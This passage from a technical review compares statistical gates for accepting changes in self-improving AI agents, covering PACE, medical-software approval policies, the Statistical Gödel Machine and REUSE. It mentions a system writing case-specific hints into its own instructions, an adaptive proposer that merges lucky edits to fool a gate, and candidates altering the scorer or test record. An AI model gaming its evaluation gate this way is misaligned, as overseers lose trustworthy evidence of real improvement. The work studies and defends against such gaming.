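| Luck in the choice of tasks, or edits that fit individual tasks | Score both versions on unused tasks, split off at random before the search |
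| Patterns that the whole benchmark shares | Score both versions on tasks from another source, or disable the suspected shortcut |
| The proposer's prior knowledge | Let the same proposer write equally many versions without seeing any tasks or scores |
| More computation per task | Give the original version the same budget |

A version that won by luck and one that contains hints about particular tasks both lose their advantage on unused tasks, so a random split can't be used to tell them apart. Reading the accepted edits can help. Zhu and Chen found that their system sometimes added hints for specific cases to its own instructions.

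When a model improves its own harness, the gains cannot come from a stronger proposer, but they can still come from shortcuts or the model's prior knowledge of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8's LiveMath score rose by 48.6 points when it was both the proposer and the model under test, and Ding and colleagues attributed the entire gain to the recurring answer choice. Testing on tasks written after the proposer's training would reduce the influence of prior knowledge, though general knowledge of similar tasks would still help.

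Several published gains were not tested on unseen tasks. Zhu and Chen's system improved from 0.359 to 0.717 in nine rounds, all measured on the same 50 tasks. The first change added 0.168, which is unlikely to be luck, but the fourth added 0.002, equivalent to a tenth of a task. They also report that their final harness, which includes one tool they added by hand, beat the coding agent Codex by 0.765 to 0.676. The comparison favours their system because it had repeatedly adapted to those tasks and Codex had not.

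The comparison of three self-modifying agents has the same weakness. On the 60 search tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 34, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 32 and SICA's 30. Each system had selected its final agent on those tasks, and a two-task lead could easily be due to luck, so the scores are weak evidence for Wang, Piękos and colleagues' conclusion that the Huxley-Gödel Machine improves agents more effectively. In these runs, GPT-5 wrote the changes and the weaker GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks, so part of each system's gain may also come from what GPT-5 already knew. Only the agent from the larger run was tested on SWE-bench Lite, so that test cannot show which of the three methods generalises best.

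## Prompt-editing agents and a sequential test for each change

Most of the agents in the last section kept or favoured changes that scored higher. In a June 2026 preprint, Shawn, an independent researcher, replaced that rule with a statistical test called PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation). Shawn compared PACE with the greedy gate on small agents that edit their own prompts.

### Forty tasks and two types of run

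The agents were Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and their main task was GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Only the system prompt could change. In each round, a separate language model proposed one edit, such as adding, rewriting, deleting or merging an instruction. The gate compared the old and new prompts on the same 40 development tasks in every round. Shawn then scored the change on an audit set of 120 tasks and counted an acceptance as false if the audit score did not rise.

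In the controlled runs, the starting prompt contained an instruction that suppressed the model's reasoning. Deleting it raised the score by more than 50 points, so each run had one large improvement available among many doubtful ones. The prompt in the stochastic runs had no such flaw, so no large gain was available and a good gate would accept almost no changes. In these runs, the agent sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes them vary from run to run. The audit used a temperature of 0, at which a model always gives its most likely answer.

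### Betting on the tasks that differ

PACE goes through the development tasks one at a time and skips those that both versions solve or both fail. It treats the rest as a betting game against the null hypothesis that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of it each time on a win for the candidate:

wealth after a win = 1.5 × wealth before

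wealth after a loss = 0.5 × wealth before

PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, which is 1/α for α = 0.05. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the candidate.

Eight straight wins are enough for PACE to accept a candidate, because wealth is 1.5⁷, or about 17.1, after seven and 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, after eight. Nine wins and one loss give a final wealth of 19.2, so PACE rejects the candidate unless the loss comes ninth or tenth, after eight straight wins have already led it to accept. The worthless edit from the first section, which changes the outcomes of ten tasks at random, passes only if the first eight are wins. Its chance of passing is therefore 1/256, or 0.4 percent, compared with 38 percent under the greedy gate and 1 percent under a sign test at the 5 percent level.

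### Why the gate may stop early

An ordinary test does not allow this kind of stopping. Suppose a developer repeats the sign test after every differing task, up to 40 of them, and accepts the candidate as soon as the result is significant at the 5 percent level. A worthless edit then passes about 14.5 percent of the time, because each repetition is another chance for a false positive. With no limit on the number of tasks, it is certain to pass eventually. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about this practice back to the 1940s. They also cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56 percent of whom admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

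The betting game avoids this problem. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each differing task is a win with probability at most one half, so the expected multiplier is at most

0.5 · 1.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 1

The bettor therefore cannot expect to gain, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop. This is the optional stopping theorem. In *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), it holds for every stopping rule, mainly because the wealth can never fall below zero. An e-process is a process whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at any stopping time.

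The error rate follows in one step. Let the bettor stop when the wealth reaches 20 or the tasks run out, and let q be the probability of reaching 20. The expected final wealth is at least 20q, and it cannot exceed 1, so q is at most 1/20. In general,

P( wealth ever reaches 1/α ) ≤ α

This is Ville's inequality, proved in 1939. It covers every time the gate might check the wealth, so stopping at a favourable moment does not raise the error above α.

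For a short test, the threshold of 20 is stricter than necessary. If the outcomes are fair coin flips, the wealth reaches 20 within 40 differing tasks only about 3.6 percent of the time. One reason is that the wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it exactly. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses the causes of this slack when the number of observations is limited.

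### How large an improvement has to be

The wealth grows by multiplication, so its typical growth depends on the average logarithm of the multipliers. If the candidate wins a share p of the differing tasks, the average growth per differing task is

g(p) = p · ln 1.5 + (1 − p) · ln 0.5

At p = 0.7 this is 0.076, so the wealth typically needs about ln(20)/0.076 ≈ 40 differing tasks to reach 20. Tasks on which the versions agree do not count, so the gate needs many more tasks in total. If the versions differ on a quarter of all tasks, the requirements are roughly as follows:

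| Share of differing tasks won | True gain | Differing tasks needed | Tasks needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 points | 10 | 40 |
| 80% | 15 points | 16 | 65 |
| 70% | 10 points | 40 | 160 |
| 65% | 7.5 points | 143 | 570 |
| 60% | 5 points | no reliable number | no reliable number |

With 40 development tasks, a candidate in this example needs a true gain of about 20 points to have a good chance of passing.

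The fixed stake causes the result in the last row. Below a win rate of about 63 percent, g is negative and the wealth tends to shrink, even if the candidate is better than the incumbent. If a candidate wins 60 percent of differing tasks, the wealth has a less than even chance of reaching 20, however many tasks the developer adds.

A smaller stake would help. Ramdas and colleagues explain that wealth grows fastest when the bets match the true probabilities, a principle that Kelly published in 1956. The ideal stake is half the wealth for a win rate of 75 percent and a fifth for 60 percent. With a 60 percent win rate and a stake of a fifth, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 150 differing tasks. A bettor who does not know the win rate can divide the starting wealth between several stakes, because an average of e-processes is also an e-process. If half the starting wealth went to each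 of these two stakes, the 60 percent candidate would need about 180 differing tasks to reach 20.

### Results with a planted improvement

The main results on GSM8K come from five runs per model in the controlled condition and three in the stochastic one. Changes in the audit score are in percentage points:

| Type of run | Model | Greedy: acceptances per run | Greedy: share false | Greedy: change in audit score | PACE: acceptances per run | PACE: change in audit score |
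|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | 1.0 | +57 |
| Controlled | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | 1.0 | +74 |
| Stochastic | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Stochastic | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 | 0.3 | −1 |
| Stochastic | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

In every controlled run, PACE accepted the planted improvement and nothing else. With the 1.5B model, the greedy gate's extra acceptances did no lasting damage on average. With the 3B model, harmful changes caused large drops in some of the greedy gate's runs, and its standard deviation between runs was 30 points, compared with 4 for PACE. Shawn says the 20-point difference in average gain could be due to chance, since there were only five runs, and claims that PACE is more reliable, not that its average gain is higher.

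A planted gain this large is easy to detect. Hu and Tang's sign test, applied to ordinary rewrites with only 16 tasks, cut the true improvement by more than half. Shawn also tried a milder condition, in which the harmful instruction discouraged reasoning and removing it added about 18 points. The greedy gate gained 18 points, though 17 percent of its acceptances were false and harmful. PACE made no false acceptances but gained only 14 points. An 18-point gain on 40 tasks gives a lead of about seven wins, and PACE requires at least eight, so this improvement is close to the smallest it can detect. The 14-point average is consistent with four runs that found the improvement and one that missed it, but Shawn does not report results by run.

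Shawn then varied α from 0.01 to 0.10 and the number of development tasks from 20 to 80 in the original 1.5B condition. PACE accepted the planted improvement at every setting. This is only weak evidence that the settings do not matter in general, because a gain of 57 points gives a lead of about 11 wins even on 20 tasks. With smaller improvements, the settings could affect whether PACE accepts a change.

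A paired test with a fixed number of tasks matched PACE in both controlled conditions, so the results do not show a benefit from sequential testing itself. They support comparing the versions task by task and requiring strong evidence. Shawn writes that the fixed-size test did worse when the settings varied, but gives no figures. A procedure for controlling the false discovery rate did worse, missing the planted improvement entirely at α = 0.01 and gaining only 41 points with 20 tasks.

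Early stopping was also meant to reduce the number of evaluations. With the 1.5B model, PACE scored 1,712 development tasks per run, 18 percent fewer than the greedy gate's 2,080. However, the published algorithm stops early only when it accepts a candidate. With one acceptance per run, that could save at most 32 paired comparisons, or 64 scores if each version counts separately, so most of the reported saving must come from something else. It may come from abandoning candidates that can no longer reach the threshold of 20, which would be safe.

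### Results with no large gain available

In the stochastic runs, the greedy gate mostly accepted noise. The false shares of 72 and 82 percent probably understate the problem because the audit labels are noisy too. If a worthless change alters the outcomes of 12 audit tasks at random, it has a 39 percent chance of raising the audit score and therefore not being labeled "false". The false shares are thus compatible with almost no real improvements among the accepted changes.

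It is less clear that the acceptances did harm. The weakest agent's 4.9-point loss is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so a 95 percent confidence interval would run from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 3. For the 1.5B agent, the standard deviation was 7.0 points, more than twice the average loss. The 3B agent's audit score did not change overall, although the audit counted every acceptance as false. If the individual changes add up to the overall change, as they should on fixed tasks with deterministic answers, nearly all of them must have been zero, which means the greedy gate was replacing prompts with others that did equally well.

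Shawn reports that the greedy gate accepted almost nothing on GSM8K without the planted flaw. The agents in that comparison presumably gave deterministic answers, since the gate accepted many changes on the same benchmark when answers were sampled. If so, execution noise caused most of the unnecessary changes. This fits the earlier argument that execution noise causes no lock-in if the loop reruns both versions.

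PACE accepted two changes in the nine stochastic runs, and the audit apparently counted both as false. Shawn gives a false share of 33 percent for the two smaller models, which fits an average over three runs where only one had an acceptance and it was false. Two false acceptances would be well within the guarantee. If PACE ran for as many rounds as the greedy gate, it judged at least 150 candidates, and a 5 percent error rate would allow an average of seven or eight false acceptances.

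The pattern was similar on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each setting had three runs. When answers were sampled, the greedy gate accepted 12 to 16 changes per run, and PACE accepted none. Between 67 and 93 percent of the greedy gate's acceptances were false. All these experiments used Shawn's own loop, one family of models and one proposer.

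### The assumption of fair outcomes

PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance for each candidate separately, so its guarantee allows an average of up to ten false acceptances over 200 worthless candidates. The gates in the next section instead divide one error budget among all the candidates in a run.

The guarantee also requires that a candidate no better than the incumbent have at most a one-half probability of winning the next task on which their results differ, given all the outcomes so far. This holds for a candidate written without any information about the development tasks, but it can fail once earlier results on those tasks shape the candidate.

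Suppose a proposer tries 16 worthless edits, each of which changes the outcome of one task, a different one each time. About eight of the comparisons end with a wealth of 1.5 and the others with 0.5, so PACE rejects all the edits. If the log records the final wealth, the proposer can identify the eight edits that won their task and merge them. The merged edit wins all eight tasks, its wealth reaches 25.6, and PACE accepts it, although its true effect is zero. This is a small version of the boosting attack on leaderboards. Ville's inequality no longer applies because the proposer chose the merged edit for winning these tasks, so the bets on it were not fair.

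Lock-in, by contrast, makes PACE stricter, because an equally good candidate facing a lucky incumbent wins fewer than half of the tasks on which their results differ. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the proposer learns from earlier results.

Shawn argues that a self-improving loop needs a test that stays valid under any number of adaptively chosen looks at the same data. But the e-process covers only repeated looks at one candidate's outcomes as they arrive, not a new candidate written after someone has seen those outcomes. Shawn acknowledges this limit and calls adaptivity across the loop "an empirical matter, not a theoretical claim". The reply to the objection is that testing each candidate at the 5 percent level keeps errors rare in practice.

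The experiments support that reply only for short runs with few acceptances. PACE accepted at most one change per run on average, so the incumbent had little chance to adapt to the 40 tasks. A harder test would include many small real improvements and a proposer that learns from every score, as an automated research agent might.

Later researchers also read the guarantee in this limited way. Sun and colleagues include PACE among the methods that require each candidate to be independent of the test data. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes PACE as controlling errors within a single round. Both groups ran PACE or a similar test in longer comparisons, which later sections report.

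In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) built a related gate that uses e-processes to test edits to an agent's harness. Sengupta treats it as an open conjecture whether such guarantees hold when an agent generates its own data and candidates. The live software-engineering runs could not test this for harness edits because Sengupta left that gate out to save time.

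## One error budget for a whole run: medical software and the Statistical Gödel Machine

PACE tests each candidate at the 5 percent level, so false acceptances can still accumulate over a long run. Medical regulators faced the same problem earlier. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers update machine-learning software, such as a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, without a separate review of each update. Manufacturers would follow a protocol that the agency had approved in advance, but the proposal did not specify how to decide whether an update was acceptable. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) compared several rules for making that decision.

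### Small losses that add up

A diagnostic program has at least two scores, its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Requiring every update to raise both would block many useful ones, so Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if it improves at least one score and lowers none by more than a fixed margin, which was 5 points in their simulations.

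Suppose sensitivity and specificity both start at 80 percent. The first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next does the reverse, leaving both at 78.75 percent. After eight such updates, both are at 75 percent. Yet all eight would pass even a test that made no errors, because each is acceptable compared with the version before it. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved.

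Comparing each update with every version approved so far prevents this. The second update in the example would fail because it is worse than the original on both scores.

A self-improving system runs the same risk if its gate accepts small declines, for instance to keep an edit that makes the agent cheaper to run. If the gate instead requires a real gain in one fixed score, that score can decline only through a testing error.

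### Approval policies and their results

In two of the simulations, the policies ended with these sensitivities (specificity was similar):

| Policy | Proposals that slowly deteriorate | Proposals that improve, then alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | no better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Test against the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Test against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
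| Limit the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Limit the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

In the simulation with deteriorating proposals, which followed the pattern of the example above, testing only against the current version allowed bio-creep. Testing only against the first version failed in the other simulation, because a large step backwards could still pass once the software had become much better than the original.

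The last two policies have guarantees, under which an approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one version approved earlier. The fifth policy limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds to 0.2. It tests each candidate against all approved versions, and the error levels assigned in those rounds add up to at most 0.2, so the limit follows from the union bound. The sixth policy's error budget grows whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark. The growth depends on proven improvements rather than approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two equivalent versions.

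Both policies use only data from patients who arrive after the manufacturer has submitted the candidate. This keeps the tests valid even if the manufacturer has learned from all earlier results.

Stricter tests delay good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version, average sensitivity over 20 rounds was 79.0 percent under a policy that approved everything, 77.1 percent under one that tested each proposal against the current version, and 75.3 to 75.7 percent under the two policies with guarantees.

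The loss is greater if the budget must cover an unlimited run instead of a window of 15 rounds. The policy then uses up its budget without regaining any, and its tests become so strict that almost nothing passes. Researchers call this alpha-death, after the usual symbol for a test's error level. Feng and colleagues conclude that an automatic policy cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss of performance, and suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years.

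Their guarantees also assume a stable patient population. When the ranking of the versions kept changing, the fifth policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for keeping the first version. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) develops policies for changing populations.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

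Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, apply a run-level budget to self-improving systems. They published the method in October 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. Where Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof that a change is useful, theirs needs statistical evidence with a limited chance of error. It works as follows:

1. Propose candidates and screen them on development data.
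2. Choose one and freeze it, along with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. Open a numbered confirmation attempt k and reserve an error level αₖ for it before seeing any results.
4. Score both versions on fresh tasks, and install the candidate only if the test passes at level αₖ.
5. Record the attempt. A failed attempt also uses up its level, and restarting the program does not reset the count.

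The levels must add up to at most δ, the tolerated probability of any false acceptance in the whole run. One choice that works for any number of attempts is

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the sum is δ · [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + …] = δ. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets a level of 2.5 percent, the second 0.83 percent, and the fortieth 0.003 percent.

To prove the guarantee, let Hₖ be the event that candidate k is no better than its incumbent, and Aₖ the event that the gate accepts it. When attempt k opens, both versions are already frozen, so Hₖ is either true or false, although nobody knows which. A valid test on fresh tasks satisfies

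P(Aₖ | everything so far) ≤ αₖ whenever Hₖ is true

Averaging over all possible histories gives P(Hₖ and Aₖ) ≤ E[αₖ]. By the union bound,

P(at least one false acceptance) ≤ E[α₁ + α₂ + …] ≤ δ

With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change is a real improvement, so the incumbent's population score never falls. This holds no matter how each candidate depends on earlier results.

The guarantee fails if a candidate can alter the scorer, the test or the record of significance levels already used, so these must stay outside the part of the system that may change. The guarantee also applies only to what the gate tested. For example, evidence that one trained model is better than another does not show that the first model's training procedure would produce a better model next time.

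### The cost of fresh evidence

Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is sufficient for a test based on Hoeffding's inequality. If the true gain is μ and the test should detect it with probability 1 − β, the gate needs

n > (2/μ²) · ( √ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β) )²

For the fortieth attempt, with δ = 0.05, a gain of 2 points and β = 0.1, the bracket is 3.22 + 1.52 = 4.74, and n is about 112,000.

Most of this comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for two versions that differ on every task. If they differ on only 10 percent of tasks, a gain of 2 points means that the candidate wins 60 percent of those. A normal approximation then gives these requirements for the fortieth attempt:

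| Test | Fresh tasks for 90 percent power |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 112,000 |
| Exact paired test | 7,000 |
| E-process with the ideal stake | 8,000, but about 5,000 on average |

A worthless candidate uses the full 8,000 unless the gate has a rule for giving up early.

The exact paired test would need about 2,600 tasks for the same gain at the first attempt, so the shrinking levels multiply the number of tasks needed by 2.7. All forty attempts together would take roughly 230,000 fresh tasks, whereas SWE-bench Verified has 500. If the developer sets a limit of forty attempts in advance, dividing δ equally among them reduces the total to about 185,000.

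With few tasks, only very large gains can pass. A candidate with no losses can pass with six wins at the first attempt but needs at least sixteen at the fortieth.

Wu and colleagues also calculated how power declines when an attempt may use at most 512 tasks. In their model, the candidate wins 55 percent of all tasks and loses the rest, for a gain of 10 points:

| Attempt | Power of their e-process | Highest power of any valid test |
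|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A better test would help, but no test could detect most such improvements at the tenth attempt.

They also prove that, in this model, a system with a fixed limit of N tasks per attempt eventually stops accepting changes. Any sequence of N wins and losses is at most 2^N times as probable for a real improvement as for a worthless candidate. The chance of accepting an improvement at attempt k is therefore at most 2^N · αₖ, and the expected number of acceptances over an infinite run is at most 2^N · δ. For 512 tasks, this bound is far too large to be used to predict when the acceptances will end.

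### Simulated runs and a trained image classifier

One simulation used a problem whose true answers are known. The system had to choose how finely a standard numerical method, Simpson's rule, divides an interval when it computes integrals. There were seven settings and 36 integrals, and a setting's population score was the share of integrals it computed within a given error tolerance. Each of 2,000 runs had 40 rounds. A candidate was a setting one or two steps away from the current one, and it first had to win more than it lost on eight randomly drawn integrals. With a tolerance of 0.001, the results were:

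| Policy | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at the 5 percent level | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then the Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Under screening alone, every run with a false acceptance included a harmful change. The average final score was still only 1.9 points lower, because later rounds could repair the damage. The run-level budget had no measurable advantage over testing each candidate at 5 percent. With the stricter tolerance of 0.0001, even screening alone made no errors, probably because the worse settings never solved an integral that the better ones missed. All three policies that accepted changes finished at 61.0 percent under that tolerance, so the confirmation tests added work without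 any benefit.

A second simulation mixed helpful, harmful and ineffective candidates. Testing each candidate at the 5 percent level led to a false acceptance in 3.4 to 4.0 percent of runs, and the run-level budget reduced this to 0.15 or 0.20 percent. Almost all of the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect. The budget also led to fewer real improvements being accepted. When the best candidates were worth 10 points, the number accepted per run fell from 1.30 to 0.32, partly because the e-process always staked a fifth of its wealth, which is slightly too much for a gain of that size.

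The revised paper also reports a real training run on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. In each of two rounds, the system trained three copies of the current classifier with different learning rates and picked the one that did best on development images. It then used an exact paired test to compare the winner with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of 49,968 images.

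The first candidate won 3,941 of the draws on which it and its parent differed and lost 954. The gate accepted it, and its accuracy on 12,804 audit images was 77.35 percent, compared with 65.36 percent for its parent. The second candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but it won 401 draws and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. A real gain of that size would have had a roughly 90 percent chance of passing, so the development gain was probably mostly luck. The second candidate was 0.04 points better than its parent on the audit images.

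Two attempts are too few to show how often the gate errs, and a test at the 5 percent level would have led to the same decisions. Wu and colleagues no longer count several earlier learning experiments as certified improvements, because the published confidence bounds do not support accepting them.

### Redrawing from the same pool

Both ImageNet-100 attempts drew from the same pool, so many images appeared in both. The test is still valid for the average over that pool. Once the gate has frozen the two versions, each image gives a fixed win, loss or tie. New random draws are independent samples of these results, even if the proposer has already seen some of the images.

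The proposer can still fit the pool itself, for instance by writing answers from earlier attempts into the agent's instructions. Such a candidate is truly better on the pool, so with enough draws the gate will almost certainly accept it, even if it is no better on other tasks. More draws do not reduce the pool's sampling noise.

Random draws are also an inefficient way to measure a deterministic classifier's average over the pool. Scoring all 49,968 images would give the exact difference and take only about twice as many evaluations as 25,000 draws. To support a claim about the population, a developer needs either new tasks for each attempt or a budget for the information that reuse reveals, which the next section describes.

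### Edits that change the data

The Statistical Gödel Machine assumes that the distribution of tasks stays the same, but an agent's edits can change the situations it meets. Sengupta builds on the method and adds a correction for this. The gate accepts an edit if

(lower confidence bound on the paired gain) − ε · W ≥ −t

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two versions' reward distributions, which is how far rewards must move on average to turn one distribution into the other. The sensitivity ε is an assumed constant, and t is a tolerance.

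W is never smaller than the difference in average reward, so the correction also penalises improvement. If an edit raises every reward by 10 points, W is 10 points, and with ε = 0.5 the gate subtracts half the gain. A positive tolerance, by contrast, allows bio-creep, because the gate compares each edit only with the current version and slightly worse edits can pass one after another.

Sengupta also changes the error level for attempt k to δ/(3.39 · k · ln²(k + 1)), and the levels still add up to δ. The new level is about the same as the old one at the fortieth attempt but six times higher at the thousandth, so a very long run loses statistical power more slowly.

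Sengupta also tried this gate in one run separate from the main software-engineering runs. The gate accepted no edits, so the agent worked in the same configuration as a control run, yet it solved 36 of 52 tasks and the control solved 29. Sengupta attributes this seven-task difference to chance. It is larger than the five-task gain reported for the full system over the same control.

### Protecting tasks that already work

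Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, split an edit's effect into two parts. Let Z be the share of tasks the current agent fails, L the contribution of those tasks to the change in the overall score, and D the average size of the change on tasks that already worked. Then

true gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) · D

If an agent fails 40 percent of tasks, and an edit contributes 6 points through those tasks while changing results on the others by 5 points on average, the true gain is at least 6 − 0.6 · 5 = 3 points. The gate requires a minimum L, sets a maximum D, and accepts an edit only if this lower bound stays positive after allowing for measurement error. With high probability, the total improvement over a run is at least the sum of the accepted edits' lower bounds, so the guarantee also covers the size of the improvement.

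The rule has a ceiling because it treats the whole permitted change as a possible loss. If it permits a D of 5 points and tasks are either solved or failed, it cannot approve anything once the agent solves about 95 percent of them, even with perfect measurement. Cai and colleagues give a second rule that subtracts only the candidate's measured losses, which removes this ceiling. But the required evaluation still grows as the agent improves. In the worst case, any reliable gate needs a number of candidate runs at least proportional to 1/u, where u is the remaining distance to a perfect score.

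Their experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, shows how many good edits a cautious gate can miss. They validated 288 modified harnesses on 48 tasks each, and only two passed. On separate audit tasks, about a third appeared to meet the same targets, though the estimates were imprecise. For one rejected harness, further runs supported a gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks. Its estimated contribution from failed tasks in validation had been 14.6 points, but with 48 tasks the lower confidence bound was only 3.8, below the required 5.

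## A benchmark reused for 200 rounds with only decisions revealed

The Statistical Gödel Machine's guarantee covers new tasks only if it uses fresh tasks for each attempt, but most developers have only one benchmark. In September 2026, Sun and colleagues published REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution), a gate that tests every candidate on the same evaluation set while limiting the probability of any false acceptance in the whole run. In return, the proposer learns after each round only which candidate, if any, the gate accepted.

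The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes REUSE's guarantee as applying to the whole population of tasks and the Statistical Gödel Machine's guarantee as applying to a reused pool.

### Every history fixes the next candidates

REUSE extends the replay argument behind the one-bit version of the Ladder to rounds with several candidates. If the proposer writes K candidates per round, the gate has K + 1 possible decisions, because it can accept any one candidate or reject them all. With K = 2, three histories are possible after the first round, and the proposer writes two candidates in response to each, so six comparisons could arise in round 2. Once we fix the proposer's random choices, its development data and the starting system, the history alone determines each comparison.

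The same is true in every later round, so the exact sign test is valid for every comparison that could arise, including those the gate actually makes.

The argument assumes that, at the start, the evaluation set is independent of everything that shaped the search, and that afterwards it influences the search only through the decisions. The proposer may otherwise use any model, data or method.

### Dividing the error among the histories

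Suppose the gate has accepted p changes before round t. Those acceptances could have happened in any p of the t − 1 earlier rounds, and each could have been any of K candidates. The number of possible histories is therefore

C(t − 1, p) · K^p

and each of them comes with K comparisons. REUSE gives every one of these comparisons the error level

δ(t, p) = α · w(t) · v(p) / [ C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1) ]

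with w(t) = 1/[t(t + 1)] and v(p) = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)]. For a given t and p, all the comparisons together use α · w(t) · v(p). The weights w(t) add up to 1 over all rounds, and the weights v(p) add up to 1 over all numbers of acceptances, so the union bound over every comparison that could ever arise gives at most α. With probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change in the run is a real improvement.

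Grouping the histories by number of acceptances makes the method usable. With eight candidates, there are 9^199, or about 10^190, possible histories before round 200. If the gate divided α equally among them, no candidate could pass, because even 200 wins on 200 differing tasks would occur by chance with a probability of about 10^−60, far more than each history's share of α. But only 662 million of those histories contain exactly three acceptances, and a run with three acceptances has to correct only for these.

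REUSE uses half of each error level for the sign test and the other half for a lower confidence bound on the candidate's gain. The sum of these bounds over the accepted changes is a certified minimum for the total improvement.

### How large a gain has to be

Let d be the share of tasks on which candidate and incumbent differ. Among dn fair coin flips, a lead of x or more has a probability of at most exp(−x²/(2dn)). Setting this equal to δ/2 and dividing the resulting lead by n gives the smallest gain that the gate can reliably detect, to a first approximation:

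minimum gain ≈ √( 2d · ln(2/δ(t, p)) / n )

For α = 0.05, eight candidates and d = 10 percent, this gives:

| Point in the run | Possible histories | Error level | Minimum gain, 2,000 tasks | Minimum gain, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 0.0016 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Round 200, no acceptances | 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Round 200, 3 acceptances | 662 million | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6.3 points | 2.8 points |
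| Round 200, 10 acceptances | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10⁻³⁵ | 8.9 points | 4.0 points |

When results differ on 200 of 2,000 tasks, the candidate has to win about 125 of those 200 in the first round, and about 160 in round 200 after three acceptances. An acceptance raises this requirement much more than a round does. In a long run, each acceptance adds about as much to the logarithm as the first 200 rounds would without any acceptances.

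The method can accept almost no modifications on the evaluation sets that agent developers typically use. If the modified agent and its predecessor get different results on ten of 100 tasks, and the modified agent wins all ten, the probability of that outcome under chance is 0.00098. The sign test requires 0.00078 or less even in the first round, so the modification is rejected.

### Why decisions alone can mislead a gate

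For a broad class of gates, the growth in these thresholds is necessary, not an artefact of a cautious proof. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that sees only decisions and still produces a false acceptance, with probability approaching 1, if the threshold grows too slowly with the number of acceptances.

The proposer gives each candidate a small real improvement and a random part that has no true effect. Suppose the gate always requires a lead of four standard errors, roughly the Bonferroni threshold for 1,600 comparisons. If the real improvement is worth two standard errors, a candidate passes only if its random part adds at least two more. With eight candidates per round, this happens in about one round in six. After about 60 rounds, the proposer has ten random parts that it knows to be lucky, and it submits a last candidate that combines all ten with no real improvement. The leads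 add up to 20 but the noise only to √10, so the candidate appears to be ahead by about 6.3 standard errors and the gate accepts it.

REUSE would require a lead of more than 12 standard errors after ten acceptances in 200 rounds. Its threshold grows with each acceptance at the same rate, to first order, as the lower bound in the proof. The construction needs both scores that are not simply pass or fail and a proposer with unusual control over the size of its improvements, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary language model would do. But it does show that hiding the scores is not enough on its own.

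### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues compared eight gates on Covertype, a public data set of forest plots, where the task was to predict whether a plot has one particular type of cover. In each of 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model proposed up to eight modifications of a classification program. Each modification could change at most two settings, such as the learning rate or the selection of input features. The modified programs were trained on 50,000 examples. The Qwen model received accuracies on 20,000 development examples, while the gate used 2,000 or 10,000 evaluation examples. Sun and colleagues estimated real improvement on an audit set of 50,000 examples. They ran every gate with the same 30 random seeds at each evaluation set size.

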